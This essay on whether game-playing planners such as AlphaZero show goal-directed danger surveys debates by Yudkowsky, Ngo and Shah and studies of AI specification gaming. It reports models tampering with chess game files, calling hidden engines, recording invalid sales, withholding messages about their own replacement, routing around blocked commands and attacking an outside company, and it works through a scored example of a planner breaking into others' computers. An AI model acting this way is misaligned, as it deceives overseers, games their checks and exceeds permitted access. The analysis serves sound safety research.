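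A desire is *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. A desire to make as many paper clips as possible is very productive, since almost anything might help or hinder the work, including people who object to it. According to Jebari and Lundborg, AlphaZero desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position under the rules, and this desire produces only further desires about the board. They deny that it has the more productive desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

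Their argument needs two more premises. First, the world can correct an agent's beliefs but cannot supply its desires. I can see from the window that it is raining, but seeing it won't make me want rain unless I already want something connected with rain. New desires must therefore come from old ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Second, a desire derived from an old one is never more productive than its source. AlphaZero can get from wanting a winning position to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the reverse. So if an agent has only unproductive desires, no amount of self-improvement will make it general.

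This answers Bostrom's worry that agent-like behaviour might emerge by itself from a powerful search. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish that worry from the case in which people build a general agent by accident. Their example is "Iron Ore AI", a machine whose goal is to produce pig iron and which has too little intelligence to seem dangerous. As it improves, it learns that there is ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. They think people are unlikely to build such a machine by mistake but do not argue the point in full.

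*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, posted on the Alignment Forum, identifies the main weakness in their argument. It points out that an agent can gain a desire through a change to the system itself, as well as by working out how to satisfy the desires it already has. A program with random parameters has no desire to win at the video game StarCraft, and training gives it one. If training could not create desires, it is hard to see how an AI could get its first desire in any domain.

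Jebari and Lundborg can answer that the first desire comes from outside, which their premise allows. But training is then an outside influence too, and it is how almost every modern AI system gets its abilities. Their argument still supports the familiar point that a finished AlphaZero will not look beyond chess, however long it thinks. It is much less reassuring about what developers may produce by training a system on broader tasks, as DeepMind was doing by 2021. According to the reply, one can also describe the training procedure as part of the agent or as separate from it, so the line between "spontaneous" and "accidental" emergence depends partly on which description one chooses.

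The reply also criticises the definitions as too loose, because if a thermostat has desires, a rock could desire to behave like a rock, and by the paper's standard it would be superintelligent at it. A commenter raised the harder case of language models. GPT-3 might have learned something about acting like an agent by learning to predict text written by people, who have goals. The commenter complained that the paper offers no way to tell such a system from Iron Ore AI except by running it.

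The premise about derived desires also faces a difficulty, because how widely a desire directs behaviour depends on what the agent knows and can do as well as on the desire. A household robot that wanted only to win one game of chess against its owner would have a goal about as narrow as AlphaZero's, but it could serve that goal by hiding the owner's glasses. Jebari and Lundborg might answer that the robot has a different desire, to win by any means, while AlphaZero's is to win within the rules of chess. But AlphaZero's games cannot show which of these desires it has, because both would lead it to choose the same legal moves.

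### What would count as evidence

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay whose argument about long tasks resembles MIRI's, offers a usable test. Under this test, a system has a want "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps steering back towards some target whatever obstacle it meets. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

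Chess programs pass this test when the obstacle is an opponent's defence, but fail it when the obstacle is outside the game, such as someone tipping over the board. Testing whether a goal extends beyond the game requires a system that knows about things outside the game, can affect them, and was not rewarded in training for doing so. One odd action would be weak evidence, since the system might have copied it from human writing or taken an instruction too literally. The evidence would be stronger if the system found a different kind of route to the goal each time an experimenter blocked one.

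Researchers could give the poster's chess-playing language model a free choice of tasks before and after its chess training, and compare its choices. If it began to give up other rewards to play chess, the poster's prediction would be wrong. Its statements about liking chess would be weaker evidence, because its training data includes many people saying the same.

Jebari and Lundborg discuss a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer steers a character through a maze to save sheep and learns to avoid a wolf that can kill the character. Tegmark saw this as a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg answer that the computer has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, and would not avoid a different predator. A similar test could check this by putting a different predator in the maze. The result would probably depend on how varied the training mazes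 were, so we could not conclude much about systems with broader training from a failure in one narrow program.

A system that completed long, varied projects in the real world and still let people interrupt it, even when it could easily evade them, would be evidence against MIRI's view. But MIRI doubts that good behaviour under observation proves much. Its researchers compare relying on it to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. This worry is reasonable for a system that can recognise a test, but it makes MIRI's view hard to refute by observing systems.

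Researchers might instead look for a goal inside the network. The LessWrong user f3mi considered how to do this for a chess program and found the problem circular. Researchers usually simplify what a network is doing by starting from some idea of what it is for, which is what they want to discover here. Another user pointed to existing work that identifies goals in chess agents, but only one step ahead.

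## What does a game leave out, according to Yudkowsky and other critics?

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky had online conversations with other researchers about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. The first, moderated by Soares on 5 and 8 September, was with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Ngo pointed out that machines already outperform people at several tasks without being able to even try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. They disagreed about which further tasks would be equally safe.

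Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point from the conversation as his main argument, because he chooses his points according to what the other person doubts. He said he had talked little about planning until people began to dispute its dangers. His remarks on planning are therefore replies to particular questions, and readers have to infer what he thinks a game leaves out from how he compared one task with another.

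### From theorems to experiments

Ngo's first example was an AI trained to prove theorems. He expected it could become far better than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that mathematics involves goals, since people prove small results on the way to larger ones, and that a theorem prover would need something like AlphaZero's outer framework to direct its search. But he thought that framework might be powerful enough without the system ever reasoning about itself. He found it plausible that a superhuman prover would be much easier to build if it did not also have to be an agent. If one machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have made building such a prover the first priority.

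Yudkowsky thought an AI that did scientific research would be much more dangerous than one that proved theorems, for several reasons. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also makes up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model that world, which a theorem prover doesn't. And a scientist designs experiments, which means searching for arrangements of equipment that will have particular effects. He said an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would be more dangerous than a prover, but maybe less so than an active scientist.

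This comparison helps separate three things AlphaZero lacks. One is the ability to act on its opponent or the machine it runs on. Unlike an experimenter, who can change the laboratory, AlphaZero can only change the position on a board. But Yudkowsky told Ngo that every output of an AI has some effect in the world, however its programmers label the task. This is true even in chess, where a surprising sacrifice can unnerve a human opponent.

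AlphaZero has no model of the world that contains its opponent. A human grandmaster may choose a risky sacrifice because the other player is short of time and frightens easily, but AlphaZero cannot play one for that reason. Its search predicts positions and considers the replies that its own network rates as promising. Its predictions don't include the people or the computer in the room. Yudkowsky described this kind of limit to Ngo without naming AlphaZero. He said an intermediate system might reason about causes and effects in only one preprogrammed domain, using a separate part of its design.

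Finally, a game leaves out results that matter after it ends. Once AlphaZero has won, no move can improve the result, and the next game begins from the usual starting position regardless of what happened in the last one. But a system working through a long series of connected tasks can gain by doing something during one task that makes later ones easier.

Yudkowsky had been interested in planning that crosses from one domain to another for much longer. Under the log, a reader traced his use of "consequentialist" to a 2007 essay, *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*. A squirrel that eats a nut in autumn burns the fat through winter, mates in spring and has offspring, but Yudkowsky wrote that only humans can imagine a chain that long across so many domains. Chimpanzees can follow a short chain. In a 1970 experiment they chose between two keys, one of which opened the first of five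 boxes that led to food, while the other began a sequence that led nowhere. AlphaZero follows chains of moves far longer than five boxes, but every link is a chess position. Its search resembles the chimpanzee's in kind and lacks the crossing between domains, such as from food to winter to mating, that Yudkowsky thought distinctively human.

### How a game player might acquire what it lacks

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, complained that stories about AI catastrophe are vague about how anyone builds the dangerous system. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero learns how a game works instead of being given the rules.

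In Yudkowsky's story, developers train an AI system on all the video games, on predicting text and images, on computer puzzles, and on physical tasks with robots and webcams. The games make it better at planning, and the variety of tasks makes it better at combining what it knows. It learns about people from hundreds of terabytes of web pages they wrote. It then works out that some of its problems involve people, and begins to make plans that influence them. It starts visibly trying to manipulate the researchers while they are still debating whether to let it trade stocks.

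Yudkowsky thought planning around people was the same kind of planning that programs already do in games. A program that plays StarCraft against people uses knowledge about people to win, and one that plays Super Mario Bros. has to understand the Goombas, the small enemies that walk across the screen. He thought this held even though people are agents themselves and much more complicated than Goombas.

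The story gives a game player the three things AlphaZero lacks. Robots and text let it act on people, web pages give it a model of them, and a long sequence of tasks gives it something to gain from one task to the next. AlphaZero's good record is consistent with the story, since DeepMind gave it none of these. But the story also assumes that skill from games and knowledge from text will combine into one planner, and AlphaZero is no evidence for that. Shah could follow the story and thought something like it would happen eventually, though perhaps not as fast. He was more doubtful that the developers would see a system manipulating people and fail to respond. Yudkowsky answered that they would recognize the warning sign and could easily make it disappear, but would have no way to fix its cause, and that other developers would meanwhile be catching up.

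Yudkowsky had given Ngo another reason to worry about MuZero in particular. Its operators can make it search further by giving it more computing time, which nobody could do with GPT-3 in 2021. He expected the first really dangerous AI to scale with computing time in some similar way. Since 2024, OpenAI and other companies have released language models that do better on hard problems when they spend longer reasoning. This weakens his distinction between language models and systems like MuZero, but it also brings language models closer to the kind of system he feared.

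### The danger is in the work

Ngo tried to separate planning from acting more carefully than Karnofsky had in 2012. He described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes out a plan. If the situation is hypothetical, the plan would work for anyone who was in it, but the planner is not trying to bring anything about. Ngo thought this differed from an agent pursuing goals in its actual situation.

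Yudkowsky agreed that the idea of a system that cares only about hypothetical problems made sense, and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous. But he argued that training a system on hypothetical problems would not guarantee that it cared only about them. And if someone described the real world to it as the next hypothetical, it would produce a dangerous plan without any internal change. Soares observed that the system would still only describe the plan, whereas an agent would carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that this difference amounts to one line of code. That is roughly true of AlphaZero, which runs the same search whether it is analyzing a position for someone or playing a match.

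To avoid the image of a scheming mind, Yudkowsky also asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no thoughts and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. If sending a certain string of DNA to a laboratory would lead to tiny machines that kill everyone and turn the planet into paperclips, the time machine might emit that string. He concluded that the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do" more than from the way of doing it.

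Soares restated the point in notes he wrote after the second session. He imagined a plan for becoming rich and famous that works almost every time anyone follows it. It would need instructions for dealing with competitors, including unusually good ways to find and exploit their weak points. He found such a plan alarming whoever or whatever wrote it, because it keeps correcting its course towards a target, and he compared it to a laser that has to refocus itself in fog. Switching off an AI or changing its instructions interferes with its plan as fog interferes with the beam, so engineers who want the AI to accept this are asking for a plan that overcomes every kind of obstacle except that one. Yudkowsky called the laser a good analogy.

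Strong chess requires constant correction of this kind, since a good plan has an answer to each of the opponent's replies. But AlphaZero has no answer to someone unplugging it, because its search can't generate that as a reply. The laser analogy therefore fits AlphaZero on the board, where such correction is harmless. Such correction becomes worrying only in a planner whose model includes its own operators.

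In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky at one point said the danger lies in how hard a system has to work to come up with its plan. He gave the example of a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is a very safe planner because it has done no work. But AlphaZero looks at many thousands of positions to find moves that no human could find, and those moves are harmless, so the amount of work can't be the whole measure. Yudkowsky's more careful statement adds that the system had to understand many complicated things in reality to devise the plan. This condition excludes chess and fits his leniency about theorem provers. It also makes his claim narrower, because the question becomes how much understanding of reality a given useful task requires.

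That question matters so much to Yudkowsky because he thinks AI will have to do something very powerful. He expected only a few developers to have general AI for the first three months to two years after it was built. In that time, one of them would need to use it for a *pivotal act*, a deed powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is self-replicating machines, too small to see, that melt all the chips used for AI. He said he didn't intend to do this and meant it only to show how powerful the act must be. He told Ngo that an AI too weak for such an act may be as safe as a rock, but it wouldn't prevent the disaster.

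Ngo asked Yudkowsky how predicting a protein's shape, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, differs from designing microscopic machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the answer might decide the argument. If designing the machines posed no new kind of problem, he said, people could perhaps do it with "AlphaFold 3, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2." He did not believe this, but could not fully explain how he knew. He did consider a narrow engineering AI that never learns about the humans around it one of the more plausible lucky outcomes.

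### Minsky's example and a chess version

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is credited with an illustration of how a harmless goal can have dangerous consequences. A program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help it. The same reasoning applies to a planner whose goal is perfect chess, which could always use another computer because the game is far too large for any computer to search completely. Chess has something like $10^{44}$ legal positions. A program that examined 60 million a second, as Stockfish did against AlphaZero, would need about $5 \times 10^{28}$ years to look at each one once.

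A smaller version, with invented numbers, shows what has to go wrong. Suppose a planner wants to win one game and scores each course of action $a$ by its chance of winning minus a cost:

$$\text{score}(a) = P(\text{win} \mid a) - c(a)$$

Playing fairly on its own computer gives the planner a 0.60 chance of winning with no deduction, so its score is 0.60. Breaking into other people's computers and using them to search further would raise the chance to 0.99. If doing so subtracts 0.05, the score is 0.94, and the planner breaks in. It needs no ill will towards the owners, and no wish to survive or to gain power for its own sake. The extra computers raise its chance of winning by 0.39, so it will take them whenever the deduction is below 0.39.

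A limited action space is one of three barriers that could stop a break-in. If the break-in lies outside the planner's action space, the planner never scores it, so a planner that can compare only chess moves plays fair. This barrier fails if a series of permitted actions adds up to a break-in, as it may for a planner that can type commands into a computer.

The penalty for the break-in may also be too high to make it worthwhile. If the penalty is 0.45, the break-in scores 0.54, and the planner leaves the computers alone. However, the planner's score includes only the penalties its designers thought to include. If they penalize only electricity use on its own machine, the planner is penalized less for using a stranger's computer than for using its own.

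Finally, the planner may not have time. Let $p$ be the chance that it gains control of the computers while they can still affect the game, and let $q$ be its chance of winning if the attempt fails. The break-in then scores

$$0.99p + q(1 - p) - c.$$

If a failed attempt does no damage, $q$ is still 0.60, and the score becomes $0.60 + 0.39p - c$. If $c$ is zero, the break-in beats fair play for any $p$ above zero. A deadline alone therefore does very little to discourage an attempt. A deadline helps when $c$ is above zero or the attempt uses up time the planner needs for the game. If failing leaves the planner with a 0.50 chance of winning, for example, the break-in is worth trying only when $p$ is more than about 0.20.

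AlphaZero's record tests only the first barrier, the limit on available actions. Its training includes no charge for resources, and although its matches were timed, it never had an option outside the game for the clock to rule out. It would also have had no estimate of 0.99 to act on, because its model does not cover what happens when a program takes over a computer. The limited services that Drexler proposes would rely on all three barriers. A service that writes software or runs laboratory equipment must be able to act on the world, so limits on resources and time have to provide the restriction that the board provided for AlphaZero. The third barrier, the time limit, cannot stop a machine that seeks perfect play in general, because such a machine has no deadline.

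### Ngo on agency as a matter of degree

Ngo replied to much of this that the ability to pursue goals in the world varies in degree, and that training can keep it low. He thought people want power largely because evolution shaped them for it. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded power, and each child had to relearn almost everything its parents knew. Nobody has trained a neural network on mathematics under such conditions. Ngo therefore expected AI to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to act on it. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could reason a little but showed hardly any agency.

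He imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret the results brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky listed such limits among the tactics he would use, but he did not trust them. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had been trained, he thought, on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) and could afterwards handle about 4,000.

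Yudkowsky's general answer was that a system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks require almost all the same skills. He argued that learning to solve hard problems in one area similarly tends to produce skills that work in others. Natural selection favored our ancestors' ability to chip flint and outwit rivals, and people with the resulting brains later built nuclear power stations.

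AlphaZero looks like an exception, since it became superhuman at chess without learning anything else. But Yudkowsky had said that how fast abilities spread beyond a task depends on the task. He expected the spread to be faster for profitable tasks and slower for theorem proving, particularly in a design that keeps pattern recognition in the network and searches separately, as AlphaZero does. His claim is therefore consistent with AlphaZero, but no result from a game could count strongly against it.

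Ngo asked Yudkowsky where the line falls between chess-playing machines and machines able to colonise galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that part of it was the ability to learn new domains. He could imagine an AI that built microscopic machines using specialised abilities, as beavers build dams by instinct. But he noted that no animal has ever smelted iron, though iron claws would be useful, and he did not expect specialised abilities to get that far by default. Ngo replied that people could supply what the specialised AI lacked, just as animals might have developed quite differently with some human help.

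Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to stating a measurable difference when Ngo asked about an AI that might spend 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on how to manipulate the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% was far too much for an AI designing microscopic machines. He thought the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished a thought about killing its operators.

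Ngo complained more broadly that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one abstraction. Yudkowsky had once stressed that AI might become powerful by improving itself, but deep learning then made rapid progress without much self-improvement. In their next conversation, Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero and the rest of the deep learning revolution had shifted his views a lot. Ngo asked why the argument about planning should hold up any better. Yudkowsky replied that the argument about self-improvement had not been refuted, and that other things had happened first.

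Ngo also asked what expected utility theory, which underlies Yudkowsky's view, had ever predicted in advance. The theory says that a consistent chooser weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme as evidence, since creatures shaped by life on the savannah had reached the moon. He also cited the prediction that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo was not satisfied, because people already knew these things and many theories can accommodate what is already known. Yudkowsky thought that with only two examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, it was reasonable to rely on past data and watch for surprises.

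Yudkowsky predicts that systems that start as large, unstructured networks will come to behave much as the theory describes when training pushes them to solve many new problems. AlphaZero cannot settle this either. It averages the results of possible continuations and prefers moves with high averages, which is close to this behavior, but DeepMind wrote that averaging into the search, so AlphaZero did not have to discover it.

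### Plans judged by their own properties

One of Ngo's suggestions bears directly on the planner that breaks into other people's computers. In a draft summary of the September debate, Shah described the suggestion as building systems that plan effectively towards goals that are properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to a human user. Ngo preferred to say that the system would aim primarily to produce plans with certain properties, which need not be only about outcomes in the world.

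An ordinary planner might lose points if it controls other people's computers at the end of the game. It could still break in, win, and give the computers back before the end, so it has a reason to hide or undo the break-in. A planner that judges the plan itself would reject any plan that includes a break-in, whatever the final state of the world.

According to Shah's summary, Yudkowsky responded that such systems are possible but difficult to build, because these properties tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans effective. In the example, the planner that refuses to break in wins 60% of its games instead of 99%. The owner of a chess computer would readily accept that lower win rate, but a developer whose rivals are willing to use the other planner might not, which is why Yudkowsky expected the first general AI not to be of this kind.

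The property also has to rule out the workarounds that a capable planner would find. If the rule is only that no plan may include a break-in, the planner may persuade a technician to lend it the computers. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the regulated person who finds another way to make money. Ngo's proposal works better with a property like deference, which would rule out both the persuasion and the break-in, but nobody can define deference as exactly as a rule of chess.

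Ngo had argued earlier that an AI could learn a goal like obedience as naturally as a goal like making paperclips. Yudkowsky answered by comparing a hunter with a book of regulations. The hunter has a simple aim and works out what to do as circumstances change, whereas a book that produced equally good behaviour would need a vast number of rules. Chess supports his comparison, since "win the game" is three words long, while a table of the right move in every position could not fit on Earth. But obedience need not be such a table, and Ngo had in mind a single high-level concept that guides choices in new situations, as winning does. Yudkowsky said there were basic reasons why paperclips would still be easier to train, but the two men ran out of time before he could explain them fully.

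### Shah on how much safety is enough

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that planning by consequences is frightening, that very ambitious plans need it, and that people will build AI that makes such plans. He remained more hopeful because he did not think a safety measure has to work against every level of intelligence. He argued that if an AI only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only when it is complicated enough to deceive the people who carry it out. Measures like that might work until AI is capable enough to help end the danger. Yudkowsky replied that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be just as dangerous if humans carried it out, and that a weaker one would achieve nothing.

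Yudkowsky then challenged Shah to say what a safe, narrow AI would concretely do to help. Shah suggested an assistant that examines a neural network and gives its parts names people can understand, and another that rewrites the network as readable code. A third would search for inputs that make an AI behave badly, so that developers could train it to behave better. He thought none of these would require much general planning. Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and wanted to try them, but doubted that they would be enough. He said that better tools of this sort would give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but wouldn't show them how to make it stop.

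This exchange was more useful than most of those about planning in general, because Shah named tasks that were neither games nor pivotal acts. An AI that interprets neural networks needs a model of something real, but that thing is a set of numbers, and the AI need not know much about its operators. Chess offers little guidance on whether several such assistants would help enough, which is a question about AI safety research.

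Shah also expected a gradual change where Yudkowsky expected a sharper one. In his view, today's systems rely on many shallow rules of thumb, which will slowly become less shallow until they amount to planning. Soares, who held something like Yudkowsky's view, wrote that one reason GPT and AlphaZero were not destroying the world was their "shallowness", and that he expected a "phase shift" once AI could make much deeper plans. He admitted that the success of shallow systems had already surprised him. If Shah is right, developers will meet moderately capable planners first and can learn from their mistakes, whereas on Soares's view AlphaZero and similar systems will have taught them little about the planners that matter. According to AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed Shah, he also did not believe that every sufficiently powerful AI would look like an expected utility maximiser.

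Near the end of the same discussion, Shah proposed training an AI to reply to messages on the internet, with users rating the replies. Yudkowsky objected that people could safely rate the replies only while the AI was too weak to fool them, and that later tasks would differ from anything in this training. Shah replied that if a car-driving AI trained on blue cars can drive red ones, an AI that has learned to behave well on easy tasks might behave well on hard ones. He saw no particular reason to expect this, but no strong reason to expect the opposite. Yudkowsky expected the AI's planning skill to carry over and its willingness to accept correction to fail, for the reason Soares had given with the laser. AlphaZero has the planning skill but has never received an instruction that it could accept or resist, so its games cannot show which of the two lasts longer.

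## What happens when a planner can reach beyond the game?

AlphaZero could win only by making legal moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, gave language models another way to win by having them play chess on a computer whose files they could read and change. Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues reported the results in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on a task by doing something its designers did not intend.

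### The Palisade chess study

The researchers told each model to beat Stockfish as Black and gave it a command line for entering its moves, according to Fortune (2025). Stockfish was far stronger than any of the models, so a model that played fairly was almost certain to lose. Each model had a scratchpad, which the researchers could read, for writing out its reasoning before it moved.

They tested seven models between 10 January and 13 February. TIME, which had the study before publication, reported these results:

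| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Tried to cheat in 37% of games without hints and succeeded in 6% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Tried in 11% of games without hints and never succeeded |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Tried only after hints |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Tried only after hints |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | Did not try |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Did not try without hints |

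Some of the cheating involved asking another chess engine for moves, and some involved tampering with the files that ran the game. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the recorded position in its favour, and Stockfish resigned.

The number of games is less certain than the percentages. TIME mentions hundreds of trials with each model, but *AI Will Cheat to Win*, an online history of such behaviour, lists 122 games for o1-preview, with 45 attempts to cheat and seven wins by cheating. Those counts do work out to 37% and 6%. If they are right, the true rate of attempts could still be anywhere from about 29% to 46% because of chance alone.

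Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the figures approximate because companies adjust their models without telling users. o1-preview cheated more often in early tests, but the rate later fell, and the researchers left those tests out of the final figures. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspected that OpenAI had tightened its guardrails. He thought the figure for R1 was too low because DeepSeek's overloaded service gave the model less time to think.

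According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on chess.com, the models cheated more when the researchers described Stockfish as "powerful". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after receiving a prompt that the article calls "spooky" and considers entrapment.

An ordinary chess game can't show whether a player aims to win by legal moves or to have the computer record a win, but this study can. In more than a third of its games, o1-preview did something that makes sense only for a player with the second aim. Yet it behaved quite differently from the planner in the previous section's invented example, which breaks into other computers whenever that raises its score. Fair play had almost no chance against Stockfish and the instructions attached no penalty to tampering, so a planner that cared only about the recorded result would have tried tampering in every game. o1-preview may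 often have missed the opportunity or treated fair play as part of the task, and the percentages don't show which.

These models were also not strong planners at chess. They lost to Stockfish, and when they tampered with a game, they used what they knew about computers. AlphaZero plays superbly but knows nothing about computers. The study therefore shows what a mediocre chess player does with a command line, not what the superhuman planner Yudkowsky worries about would do.

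### Was it cheating?

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available, including rewriting the board. López adds that the researchers may not have told the models to keep to legal moves, and that he would call it an alignment problem if a model had broken such an instruction.

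The objection works better against the word "cheating" than against the finding. Someone who asks a program to win a chess game normally wants it to play chess, and o1-preview's note about not having to win fairly suggests that it had some notion of the difference. Still, if an ambiguous request caused the behaviour, a clearer one should remove most of it.

An experiment from 2026 comes close to testing this. That September, Dean Valentine published a new chess test of the same kind, in which a model plays an unnamed opponent (Stockfish) and can reach a chess engine. Asking the engine for a move counts as cheating. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test, then changed one sentence of the instructions. The stated aim in Valentine's version was to measure the model's "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". In the new version, this became its "chess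 ability with other players".

With the original sentence, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. With the new one, the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Even the smaller change, from six games to none, would occur only about once in fifty tries if the wording made no difference.

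Phan and colleagues explain the drop by noting that no language model can beat the best chess engines by its own play. A model given an impossible task may conclude that it is supposed to find another way. *Winning at All Cost* (2025), a related experiment with tic-tac-toe, has the same weakness. The model plays X from a position in which O already threatens to complete both diagonals, and X can block only one. The computer in that experiment exists only in the prompt, so the model can only write down what it would do.

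Bergstrom and López were therefore right about a good deal, but the impossible assignment does not explain all the cheating. In the same researchers' board games, the model starts chess or Go from a favourable position against another model, so it has a fair chance of winning honestly. The opponent's settings show where to reach a strong engine, and calling that engine counts as cheating. Grok 4.7 cheated in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, Astra in 25% and Fable 5.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

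DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour at board games would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere. It did not cheat at board games, but it cheated in every episode in five of the benchmark's nine other categories, including creative writing and professional office work.

Telling models not to cheat helps some much more than others. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to every task, Astra's average score for cheating across the ten categories fell from 47% to 3%, and neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 cheated at chess. Gemini 3.8 Flash still used the engine in 87% of its chess games. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that such requests barely worked. Asking for only the methods the task's designer probably intended raised the cheating rate in its test from 80% to 95%.

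Someone also has to think of a rule against cheating. Phan and colleagues deliberately leave out most prohibitions. They argue that an interviewer does not list every forbidden trick, and that a list would reveal to the model what the examiner is checking.

### Beyond chess

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, criticize the Palisade study for relying on a single toy setting. They built eight others, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant has to decide whether to show its user a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two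 Claude models did so least often.

These situations are closer to paid work than chess is, though the researchers kept several of them simple so that weak models could take part. None requires much planning, and recording one bad sale takes a single step. The results are therefore better evidence about what models will do for a score than about how far ahead they plan to get it.

A stronger sign of persistence is that agents often look for another way when someone closes off a shortcut, according to MIRI's review of the evidence, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands that agents had been using to find answers, the agents tried to get the same result with other commands. This kind of persistence counts as evidence of wanting under the behaviourist test described earlier. According to noze's *The METR investigation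 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI agents left a cyber evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, and METR concluded in August that their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved, but that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. On one benchmark of long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less often.

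### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, built to prove theorems, is an example of applying a planner like AlphaZero to a wider subject without giving it unrestricted access to a computer. Thomas Hubert, who had worked on AlphaZero, is first author of the *Nature* paper describing it, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

The system works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The "position" is what remains to be proved, and a "move" is a *tactic*, a line of text that transforms it. To prove that $n^2 + n$ is always even, for example, one tactic could split the problem into the case where $n$ is even and the case where it is odd, leaving two easier statements to prove. The system wins when Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepts the whole proof.

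A chess program can always start a new game to train on, but somebody has to write mathematical problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. AlphaProof's main training used about 80 million formal problems. When a problem is particularly hard, AlphaProof can also generate variants of it and train on those while it works on the original.

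At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, far longer than contestants have. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and one called Aristotle that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad.

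The effects a planner's actions can have matter more than the number of actions available to it. AlphaProof's action space is much larger than AlphaZero's, since nobody could list every line of text that might serve as a tactic. Because Lean is also a programming language, a system free to write any Lean code could do more than prove theorems. AlphaProof's operators keep it harmless by deciding what its code may run and by counting only accepted proofs as success.

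No published report appears to describe AlphaProof doing anything off task, such as interfering with the checker. This is reassuring about AlphaProof but does little to settle the argument, because misbehavior by a theorem prover would have surprised nearly everyone. Yudkowsky and the MIRI employee in the chess-bot discussion had both allowed that theorem provers might be fairly safe.

Specification gaming is possible even here, in a mild form. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a translation drops "positive" from "positive whole number", the claim may fail at zero, and AlphaProof can succeed with a useless proof that refutes a claim nobody intended. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits formal checking with completely eliminating specious reasoning. That is right for the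 steps of a proof, but formal checking doesn't catch this kind of translation error.

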